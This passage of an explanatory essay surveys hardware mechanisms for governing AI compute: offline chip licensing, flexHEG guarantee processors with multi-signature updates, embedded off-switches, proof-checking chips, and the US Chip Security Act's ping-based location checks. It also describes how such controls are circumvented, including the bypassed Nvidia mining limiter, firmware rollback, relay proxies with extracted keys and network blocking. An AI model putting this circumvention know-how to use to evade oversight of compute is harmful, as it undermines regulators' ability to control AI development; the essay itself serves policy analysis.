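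If no correction is good enough, the operator has to replace the chip. Bajic says Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. That is quick for a chip, but it doesn't include the time to retrain and test the model, or to install the new chips in every server. An operator who also has GPUs could run the corrected model on them in the meantime, which is one advantage of AMD's plan to combine GPUs with fixed chips. An operator who has only fixed chips must either run the faulty model or switch it off until the new chips are installed.

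The HC1 already has one defect of this kind. To save space, Taalas stored the weights with only three or six bits each, which makes the answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Bajic says no standard format for such small numbers existed when design work began. The second generation will use a standard four-bit format, but this doesn't help the chips already made.

### Doctorow's objection

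Fixed circuits are safe from reprogramming because they do only one thing. Most buyers want a general-purpose computer, and lawmakers might want one that does everything except a few forbidden things. The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued in his talk *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011) that nobody knows how to build a computer with such exceptions.

Doctorow compared two requests to a parliament. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is easy to write, because a car without the phone is still a car. A rule that wheels must not work for bank robbers is hopeless, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Doctorow thought lawmakers treated computers like cars, when computers are more like wheels. A computer runs spreadsheets because it can follow any instructions, as Turing's universal machine does, so it has no spreadsheet part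 that an engineer could take out.

A company that sells a computer as a single-purpose "appliance" is therefore selling a complete computer with software that stops the owner from using it for anything else. The owner could remove that software, so the company has to make it hard to remove, and Doctorow expected companies to do this by hiding it. His main example was Sony, which sold six million music CDs containing software that secretly installed itself, stopped other programs from reading the songs and made the operating system misreport what was running. He also criticised secure boot on PCs, which protects owners who choose the keys themselves but restricts what they can run if somebody else chooses them.

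Doctorow admitted that some programs would frighten even him, and gave radios as an example. Radio rules had assumed that a radio's properties stay fixed after manufacture, but the owner of a software-defined radio can turn it from a baby monitor into an air traffic control transmitter by loading a different program. The US telecoms regulator had asked for comments on whether to require locks on all such radios. Doctorow still expected bans on particular programs to fail, as bans on copying music had.

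His claim about secrecy is weaker than the rest. A games console can openly block unsigned programs. Buyers know this when they pay for it, so they aren't deceived about their lack of control over the machine. The argument shows that a restriction has to be out of the owner's reach, but not that it has to be hidden.

EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing*, a reply from a group Doctorow once helped direct, objected that technology companies depend on fast general-purpose processors and won't abolish them. The group expected computing to move to the cloud instead, as AI largely has. People who use a hosted model have no control over the machine it runs on, so Doctorow's objection matters more for AI that people run on their own computers, and for companies that buy AI chips and don't want the seller to decide what they run.

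### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a result that seems to support Doctorow, though Doctorow didn't mention it. Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program will ever delete its owner's files. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation, where it can't touch real files, and then deletes the owner's files. The new program reaches the deletion only if P finishes, so they could use the checker on it to find out whether P ever finishes.

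Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine whether P finishes for every P. If such a test existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. D runs forever if the program would finish, and stops if it wouldn't. D would then finish on its own text if and only if it didn't finish, which is a contradiction. Therefore neither a perfect test for finishing nor a perfect checker for deleted files can exist.

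Rice's theorem rules out a chip that accepts every safe program and refuses every dangerous one. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, because the theorem concerns a single method that works for all programs. A single pass through a neural network is also easier to analyze in one respect, because it has a fixed number of operations and always finishes.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But a Commodore 64 has up to 2^524,288 states, a number with about 158,000 digits, so the check is not feasible in practice.

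### Chips that demand a proof

A checker can avoid the problem by rejecting programs it can't verify. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose hardware that works this way. Each program would come with a mathematical proof that it obeys a published set of rules, and the chip would run the program only after checking that the proof is valid. The computer scientist George Necula introduced this idea in the late 1990s and called it proof-carrying code.

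The proposal depends on proofs being hard to find and easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40. If a prover can split the task into two proofs of length 20, it has only about 2.1 million strings to try, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to break proofs into steps. The time it takes to check a proof is proportional to its length, and a checker for one widely used system, Metamath, is 300 lines of code. People would have to understand the rules and this checker, but not the program or the proof, both of which an AI could write. The checker is the only part Tegmark and Omohundro would forbid an AI to write.

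But the chip would also refuse many safe programs. On an idealised computer with unlimited memory, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If they all had one, a checker could judge any program correctly by running it and watching for a violation while also searching through all possible proofs in order of length. One of the two searches would always succeed, but Rice showed that no such checker can exist. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that on a real, finite computer every safe program does have a proof, but it may be far too long for anyone to find. They accept "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly enormous expense to get a guarantee. They don't estimate how much useful software their chips would reject.

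A chip like this would answer Doctorow's technical point, since it is a general-purpose computer that refuses forbidden programs without hiding anything. It wouldn't give control back to the owner, who still couldn't run a harmless program that lacked a proof. The checker would also have to be correct. If it is permanent, mistakes in it can't be fixed, as with the Xilinx chips, and if its maker can update it, customers have to trust the maker again.

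### Whether anyone can prove an AI model safe

The toy mail filter blocks any message that scores above 3. A simple proof can establish a useful rule, that the filter never blocks a known sender whose message has four links or fewer. Such a message scores at most 2 × 4 − 5 = 3, so the rule holds for every possible message and no testing is needed. With the adapter that adds 5, the same message scores 8 and the proof fails. A proof about etched weights would therefore have to cover any adapter as well.

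Users care most that the filter never blocks a message they want, and nobody can write that rule down in terms of links and address books. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with language models. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a rule such as "Don't harm humans" has no formal version yet, and suggest starting with rules that are easy to state, for example that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. Such rules mostly concern the software around a model.

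Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect proofs for today's kind of model, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would do the learning, and other AI tools would then translate what they had learned into ordinary code that comes with a proof, so the programs that run on the chips would generally not be neural networks. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, nobody had done this for a powerful model. People had produced a proven operating system core, seL4, but only "with gargantuan effort", and AI able to verify code automatically at the necessary scale was, they said, still lacking. They also worried that a model might have to be as intelligent as a person before it could turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late.

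AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, which helps with one part of the plan but not with deciding what to prove. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a deeper objection, quoting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. A proof about an AI's effects on the world relies on assumptions about physics and the AI's surroundings, and may become worthless if those turn out to be wrong. Goertzel suspected that any provably safe design would need an impossible amount of computing power.

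A more modest version of the proposal looks achievable sooner. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest requiring a model, even one nobody understands, to supply a proof for each action it recommends, with secure hardware blocking any action that lacks one. This could work for an exact rule, such as one that keeps a drone out of a certain area, but it would not work for a chatbot's medical advice. They also expect society to revise the rules, and they propose a fixed voting procedure for doing so, so even these chips would have to accept updates.

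## AI chips that enforce rules their makers can update

An AI chip could enforce a simple rule with technology that mostly exists, whereas a chip that requires mathematical proofs would need advances nobody has made yet. In the simplest design, the chip stops working unless its owner keeps renewing a permit. A more ambitious design adds a second processor that monitors what the AI chip computes. Both let someone tighten or relax the rules on chips already in a customer's data centre, and most of the debate about them is over who should have that power.

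Interest in these designs grew out of US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The agency in charge of the controls asked for technical ideas to support them. Chip makers may have a reason to cooperate, because a chip that a regulator can switch off might be legal to sell to customers who can't buy advanced chips now.

### Offline licensing

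*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops a minimal version of offline licensing, an idea from two earlier reports. The chip runs only while it holds a valid licence from a regulator. The maker could add this to existing chips through a firmware update.

A licence is a small file containing the chip's serial number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use.

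For example, a chip with serial number 4071 might have used licences up to number 12. The regulator then issues licence 13, which allows 10^15 cycles (the figure in Petrie's own example).

- When the chip starts, it first checks its firmware's signature as usual and then looks for a licence. It accepts number 13 because the regulator's signature is valid, the serial number is its own and 13 is higher than 12.
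- It records number 13 as used and adds 10^15 cycles to its meter.
- The meter counts down as the chip works. At 1.6 billion cycles a second, it reaches zero after 625,000 seconds, or a little over seven days.
- The chip then looks for another licence. If the owner has obtained number 14 in the meantime, work continues. Otherwise the chip shows an error message and refuses to compute anything.

The owner can't use number 13 again, because the chip now accepts only higher numbers, and can't use it on another chip, because that chip has a different serial number. An owner who switches the chip off after two days loses the remaining five days, because this design doesn't save the meter reading.

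The licensing is "offline" because the chip needs no internet connection. The owner can fetch the licence on another machine and transfer it to the chip. To stop the chip, the regulator withholds the next licence rather than sending an order, which the owner could block. Owners could stockpile licences in advance, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for evidence that the old ones have been used before issuing more.

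The chip must record used licences somewhere the owner can't erase, and the obvious place is the one-time fuses that also store the firmware's minimum version number. Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If it had a hundred and used one per seven-day licence, they would run out in just under two years, or sooner if the owner restarted the machine. Longer licences would solve this, but the regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

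### Two keys and an old version

The regulator signs the licences for such a chip, but the maker signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. The maker could therefore replace the regulator, or remove the licensing altogether, by signing a new version of the firmware. A government with power over the maker could have it do the same.

Petrie thinks chip makers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. He also suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, sign each licence. This would protect against the theft of one regulator's key, but not against someone stealing the maker's key or persuading an employee to sign altered firmware.

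The owner of a chip that has already been sold could install the update and then go back to the old firmware, which has no licensing in it. Rollback protection prevents this only after the chip has raised its stored version number. Petrie proposes that the owner raise this number during installation and then prove it to the regulator with an attestation report. Nothing in the chip makes an owner install the first update, so he suggests requiring it by law, or making the warranty or easy approval of future chip purchases depend on it.

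The owner gets some privacy because a licensed chip doesn't report what it computes. But the regulator can ask for any information on the application form, including the purpose of the work and the location of the chips, so the owner's privacy depends on the law that governs the regulator.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia had already tried restricting what buyers could do with its chips. In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming graphics cards that gamers couldn't find them in shops. That February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut their speed by about half, without slowing games. Ethereum was then the most popular currency to mine on such cards. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of products, and later that year it added the limiter to new units of several other cards.

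The limiter relied on checks between the card's chip, its firmware and the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card. Within about three weeks, Nvidia published a test version of the driver that omitted the limit for the RTX 3060. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Mining programs then recovered part of the lost speed on the other cards, and in May 2022, just over fourteen months after the first launch, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the limit's purpose.

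This is an imperfect test of offline licensing. Petrie points out that licensing is probably simpler to build, because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. The miners' success at disguising their work therefore counts more against rules that forbid particular computations than against licensing. Nvidia's own mistake shows a risk in every design that relies on signed updates. Rollback protection wouldn't have stopped the faulty driver, because it was newer than the one it replaced.

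Chip companies still have a commercial motive to control how their chips are used. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that these companies might use hardware mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example to stop customers from training AI on large numbers of cheap gaming chips. A mechanism that governments want for safety could also help a company protect its prices.

### A second processor inside a sealed box

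In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, set out the requirements for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a device that could enforce much more detailed rules. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) gives two conditions that distinguish flexHEG from other proposals. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently ruining the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

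A flexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor, which is small and ideally open-source, checks what the AI chip is doing. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and detects attempts to break in. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor sits on the only route for data and instructions into the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. They suggest building it into the network card that connects the chip to others in the data centre, since a third party could replace that card without redesigning the AI chip.

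When data arrives at the interlock, the guarantee processor checks whether the planned or completed work obeys the rules. If it does, the processor encrypts the results so that only approved devices can read them, and attaches a signed record of how they were produced. If it doesn't, the processor can block the work. When sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy circuits in the AI chip so that nobody can use the chip again.

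One possible rule limits the arithmetic used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers). Counting across many chips is difficult because chips that share work can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept only one running total, A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

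Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a list of sources. When B's result comes back, the list attributes 2,000 to A and 1,000 to B. A has already counted its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000, for a total of 3,000. With a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes such chips normally exchange. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this sort of check, because the processor counts operations as they happen and doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

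*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processors could combine their records into one signed statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. The regulator would not need to see the records, and the statement wouldn't reveal the exact amount of computation or anything about the model's design. This matters most between rival governments, which might agree to limits but would not let each other's inspectors read their code.

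### Who signs a new rule

A flexHEG could require several valid signatures before accepting a firmware update, whereas an ordinary device requires only one, usually the maker's. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure as a short program that hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures one by one. The program skips signatures from unrecognized parties and repeat signatures from the same party, and it accepts the update once it has counted enough valid ones.

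If five governments hold keys and the device needs three signatures, no government can change the rules alone, and no two can block a change that the other three want. The device could also require different numbers of signatures for different types of update, such as four for entirely new firmware and three for moving a training limit within an agreed range.

Updates can also change who can sign later updates. This lets a scheme start with one country and admit others later without new chips, which Dalrymple counts as a requirement. But if any three of five governments can change the list of signers, they can remove the other two. Smaller members would therefore want a higher threshold for changing the list than for anything else.

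The device also needs a way to handle an owner who ignores an update. This hardly matters if a flexHEG only reports on the work it does, because the report includes the version of the rules it applied and the reader can reject an old one. But if the flexHEG is supposed to enforce the rules, the signers need a way to make the owner install new ones. Petrie and Aarne again propose a licence, this time one that specifies the lowest acceptable firmware version. When the licence expires, a chip with older firmware stops working.

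Petrie and colleagues mention updates every three months as an example, while Dalrymple wants updates to be possible perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. An owner with a three-month licence could go on doing something dangerous for up to three months after the signers had banned it. Ten-minute licences would make a data centre depend on a constant supply of signed messages from abroad. The messages could arrive over a one-way link, so the owner would know that no data was leaving through it.

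### What protects the owner

Dalrymple's requirements protect the owner as well as the regulator. The device must not help any authority to watch the owner's work covertly, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware", and it may stop a computation only under a policy that the authority has disclosed. All of this must also work over a one-way link or with no link. The owner should be able to rely on the device to keep data secret and unaltered, and the authority should be able to rely on it to block forbidden work, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner.

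The promise about future updates is the hardest to keep, because enough signers could approve a version that reports on the owner. To prevent this, the device would need a permanent bottom layer of firmware that rejects certain kinds of rule no matter who signs them. For the same reason, Dalrymple wants updates to be able to rule out future policies irreversibly.

Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, conclude that restricting future updates is most likely not feasible in early versions. Engineers would first have to define exactly what counts as a "backdoor" or as "phoning home", in a language flexible enough to express useful rules and simple enough to reason about. They would then have to get the permanent layer right the first time. Even then, the governments in charge might not agree to limit the updates they could make later.

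A baseline ruleset offers more limited protection. It is a permanent set of permitted uses that the device returns to when a licence expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It might permit any work on a small group of chips, or let anyone run a particular approved model. But approval can't be withdrawn if the model later proves dangerous, and a loophole in the baseline would be as permanent as the faults in the Xilinx chips.

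They suggest preserving the spirit of Dalrymple's idea without forced updates. The device would produce evidence about its work, and the owner would decide whether to share it. An owner could also commit to a rule for a fixed period, during which even the owner couldn't remove it. Governments could still require owners by law to hand over the evidence, but the order would then come from a law that people can read and challenge in court rather than from a firmware update.

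### Off-switches throughout the chip

An attacker who defeats one well-chosen component of either firmware licensing or a flexHEG may defeat the whole mechanism. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the AI chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without breaking the functions they control.

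Every block handles its own licences:

- When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, so the part it controls doesn't work.
- The block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip.
- The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
- The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the part stops again.

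The random number stops the owner from using a licence twice. Petrie makes it 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 values. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use fewer than four trillion of them, so a block has a negligible chance of ever repeating a number with a known licence.

Adding 10,000 of these blocks to Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, would increase its area by about half a percent. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would need fewer than 400 million, compared with the H100's 80 billion.

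Here the authoriser's public key is part of the circuit, so no firmware, however many people sign it, can replace the authoriser or switch off the check. For the same reason, nobody can cancel a stolen key on chips already sold, and if every copy of the secret key were destroyed, the chips would never run again. As precautions, Petrie proposes splitting control of the key among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping backups in several countries.

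An update couldn't replace the signing method either, even if quantum computers or better mathematics broke it. Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, some using other signing methods and some using no cryptography, so that one discovery wouldn't open them all.

The blocks contain no information about AI models and enforce only one rule, that the chip needs a licence to work. The authoriser sets any other policy through its conditions for granting licences, which it can change overnight without modifying the chips.

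| | Licensing in firmware | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule on a sold chip? | The maker, with new firmware; the regulator, by changing its conditions for a licence | Any group of approved signers that is large enough | Nobody can change the circuit; the authoriser can change its conditions |
| Who checks the change? | The chip checks the maker's signature; outside auditors could test the firmware | The guarantee processor counts signatures; outsiders can study the open-source code | Nobody, unless the law requires a review of the conditions |
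| Who can see it? | The owner sees a new version number, but not necessarily what has changed | Everyone, if the signers publish the rules | The owner finds out when a licence is refused |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, if the maker signs a newer version | Yes, if enough signers agree, except for limits made irreversible | Yes, by issuing licences again |

### Why anyone would want updatable rules

AI changes faster than data centres replace their chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build a flexHEG into all the leading chip designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. A rule fixed at the start would therefore be roughly four to eight years old before it covered most of the important hardware. By then developers might have found a way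 to make dangerous models with less computation, which a fixed limit on training would miss. A fixed rule could also keep blocking work that had turned out to be harmless.

Updates are also the only practical way to repair the guarantee processor itself, which runs complicated software that determined opponents will attack.

The argument against updatable rules is that whoever controls the updates controls the chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" in a worldwide scheme of this kind, and say that the power to set rules would let its holder exert great influence using few resources. As one example of a rule, Dalrymple suggests tradable permits for running advanced AI agents, with perhaps 50,000 permits worldwide. If the necessary signers approved, the same device could enforce a limit of 5,000 permits, or assign them all to one country. A fault in the signature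 check, like the one in AMD's microcode, could give that power to an unauthorized person.

Requiring signatures from several rival governments protects against abuse by any one of them, but it gives less protection to a company or dissident that all of them dislike. Petrie and colleagues argue that states convinced of a danger comparable to nuclear weapons would impose some kind of control anyway, and that a flexHEG would at least be more private and open than the alternatives. This argument is persuasive for devices that only report. Devices with forced updates would give governments a new power, and the argument for them depends on the danger being as great as the devices' supporters fear.

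Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has doubts about adopting hardware mechanisms prematurely. The designs above give good reasons for caution. If a government required one before independent testers had tried to break it, data centres would fill up with chips whose permanent parts might be faulty. The government might also relax other precautions in return. O'Gara and colleagues hope that reliable mechanisms could reduce the need for export controls, but say governments might need extremely high confidence before giving up any of those controls.

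Waiting also has risks, since hardware takes years to develop and governments may want it quickly. A sensible compromise would be to fund research and testing now and decide later whether to require anything. Petrie and colleagues propose something close to this, starting with devices that report and with simple seals and cameras for physical security. Early use would reveal faults before anyone relied on the devices to enforce a treaty.

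### What remains unsolved

The designers acknowledge that much is still missing. Petrie and Aarne write that governments could probably break into the best enclosures available today, and that outsiders can't easily estimate what it would cost them per chip. An AI chip also makes the enclosure harder to build. It can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through walls meant to let nothing in. Technicians need openings to replace parts that fail, but attackers could use the same openings. A false alarm could also destroy a very expensive chip.

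Dalrymple is more optimistic about the software. He cites a US military research programme that ended in 2017 as evidence that people can write programs with no exploitable bugs, and expects AI to make this much cheaper. He thinks protection against physical attack is less certain. Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify so much trust in a new device before it had been widely used, and would keep occasional inspections. The inspectors would need a register of who owns each chip and where it is, which Dalrymple's original plan was meant to avoid.

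Other problems would remain even if the hardware were perfectly secure. A guarantee processor can't determine whether someone searching a program for security holes intends to repair them or break in. It may not detect that several small models, each within the limits, belong to one larger system. Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a processor to check. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) supports hardware controls as an alternative to restricting downloadable models, but lists older hardware among the difficulties. Millions of ordinary chips already run small models without any enforcement mechanism, and they will continue to do so.

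Of the three designs, these sources report a prototype only for flexHEG. The LessWrong post *Can hardware save us from software* describes a successful demonstration of an early version in November 2024, the same month flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail. These measurements can give clues about the kind of work the chip is doing, but the prototype is far less capable than an interlock that can block that work. The 2024 memo forecast convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. According to the LessWrong post, flexHEGs were not ready for use and no flexHEG project was active when it was written.

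In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working version for leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million, and thought deployment might take two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing hardware. They wanted devices ready by 2027, in time for the largest new data centres. Offline licensing in firmware should be far quicker. Petrie estimated three months for a first version and six for a sturdier one, and Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. But only a chip's maker can sign its firmware, and in 2026 Petrie's design and the embedded off-switches still exist only on paper.

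## Tracking chips after sale: the US Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing a much simpler measure than any of these designs. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would make exporters check whether advanced AI chips have ended up somewhere forbidden, such as China. It wouldn't restrict what a chip may compute or require a chip to have a licence to run. Opponents still say it would put a backdoor into American chips.

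The bill responds to smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed only a little over ten schemes, so any total depends heavily on a guess about how much goes undetected. Nvidia disputes the scale, saying in October 2026 that the authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

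### Which chips, and what kind of check

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the U.S. Congress by Senator Tom Cotton, covers advanced AI chips (export-control categories 3A090 and 3A001.z) and the computers built around them (4A090 and 4A003.z). It also covers any similar category that later replaces one of these.

Every covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The definition covers any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, which could be anything from a special circuit to a seal on a server. Cotton's text narrowed this by requiring the mechanism to verify the chip's location.

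Later drafts gave companies more ways to comply. A draft that the House Rules Committee received in July 2025 listed inspections at the buyer's site, certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips, and location checks by network signal. Another, received that August, doubled the main deadline to a year. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of that version and compares its deadlines with the original ones.

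| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee's bill, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably verify, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What companies must report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or shows signs of tampering | Any case where the mechanism can't rule out illegal diversion, after a reasonable time to check or repair it |
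| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| What follows the study | Commerce must require any mechanism it judges appropriate, within two years | Commerce may require such mechanisms, within two years |

The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, would choose the mechanism, and a single one would satisfy the bill. A company might therefore comply through inspections, without changing its chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects to the bill's wording, which asks for "periodic" inspections, because a smuggler who knows the date can bring the chips back for the day.

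Most of the changes favour the industry, but the reporting rule became stricter in one respect. The 2025 text required a company to report when it learned of a problem. The 2026 text would also require it to report a chip that stopped responding, unless the company could explain why within a reasonable time.

Stronger mechanisms could take four years to arrive, two for the study and two more for the requirement. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff.

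### The clause on kill switches

Cotton's text directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to require the methods it found appropriate. A kill switch, which can disable a chip remotely, fits that description.

Supporters answer with a clause that wasn't in Cotton's text. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes it. Nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.)

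The Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which overstates the clause. The clause means that this Act doesn't require them, so a chip maker could still build one, and Congress could still require one in another law.

### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

The network-signal check, which supporters call a ping, relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A trusted "landmark" server in the city sends the chip a new random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and measures how long the reply takes.

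Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal goes both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds means the chip is at most 100t km away.

- A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in Shenzhen.
- A reply after 2 milliseconds puts it within 200 km.
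- A reply after 40 milliseconds puts it within 4,000 km. It could be in Shenzhen, or it could be down the road on a slow network.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can look further away than it is but not closer. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually well within the distance limit even when nobody has delayed its reply deliberately. Radio signals travel through the air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so the strict limit for a 10-millisecond reply is 1,500 km, but a smuggler would need a private radio link across the South China Sea to exploit radio's higher speed.

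The landmark's location matters. The same 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, because the chip could be in Shenzhen, less than 900 km away. The Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). By the formula above, that requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it, so the landmark must be nearby. Transformer reports an estimate that covering the world's main data centres would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

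*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the policy research institute IAPS, concluded that locating a chip by signal delay is much less precise than using GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

A smuggler could cheat by leaving a computer in Kuala Lumpur that passes messages on to a chip in Shenzhen. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* includes spoofing through such proxies among its objections. A proxy would fool a check that looks only at internet addresses, but it can't beat a timed check on its own, because it has to wait at least 25 milliseconds for the chip in Shenzhen to sign the number. If the smuggler can extract the chip's secret key and give it to the proxy, however, the proxy can reply at once. This is plausible, because researchers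 have already extracted the secret behind the equivalent key in AMD's Milan processors.

### What a ping can't show

A chip can't reply to the server if it is switched off or on a network with no outside connection. A chip that doesn't reply might be in a warehouse in Malaysia or running in a sealed-off data centre in China. Its last good reply proves only where it was at that time. The stricter reporting rule matters because it lets an investigator at least start with the chips that have stopped replying.

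Chips can also be silent for innocent reasons. Some data centres cut themselves off from outside networks for security, and the industry's trade associations argued that these couldn't comply. The Fund answers that such sites can use inspections or certificates instead. That seems right, though smugglers would then know which sites to imitate.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check while training a model for a customer in Beijing. A separate bill deals with this kind of remote access.

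Even with these gaps, pings look better than most of the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The checks were inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation by ping. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only in-person inspections and pings met all four conditions. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings. He still said that pings have "serious limitations", and he would keep inspectors to follow up the leads that pings produce.

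### Chips that are already abroad

The bill's main requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it doesn't directly cover one already running in a foreign data centre. An update could technically add the required check to such a chip. IAPS found that adding it with software alone was feasible and fairly cheap. James Petrie, who designed the licensing scheme and off-switches in the previous section, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already inside its processors. Transformer also reports estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and perhaps six months to put a system in place. The method has already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100.

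The owner has to install the update, and an owner who has smuggled the chip is the least likely to do it. Even a perfect update would therefore locate few of the chips already in China. It would mostly help with chips that honest buyers hold now and might resell later. Nvidia could pressure other owners in the ways Petrie suggested for licensing.

Whether an owner could later remove the check depends on where Nvidia puts it. An administrator can delete ordinary software, but firmware with rollback protection is harder to remove. In both cases, the owner could block the signal at the network, and the chip would then be one of those that don't respond.

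### Is tracking a backdoor?

At the end of July 2025, within three months of the bill's introduction, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In Transformer's view, the tracking bill had fed the regulator's suspicions. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. In August its chief security officer wrote that building them in "would be a gift to hackers" (Freedom Bunker, *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026).

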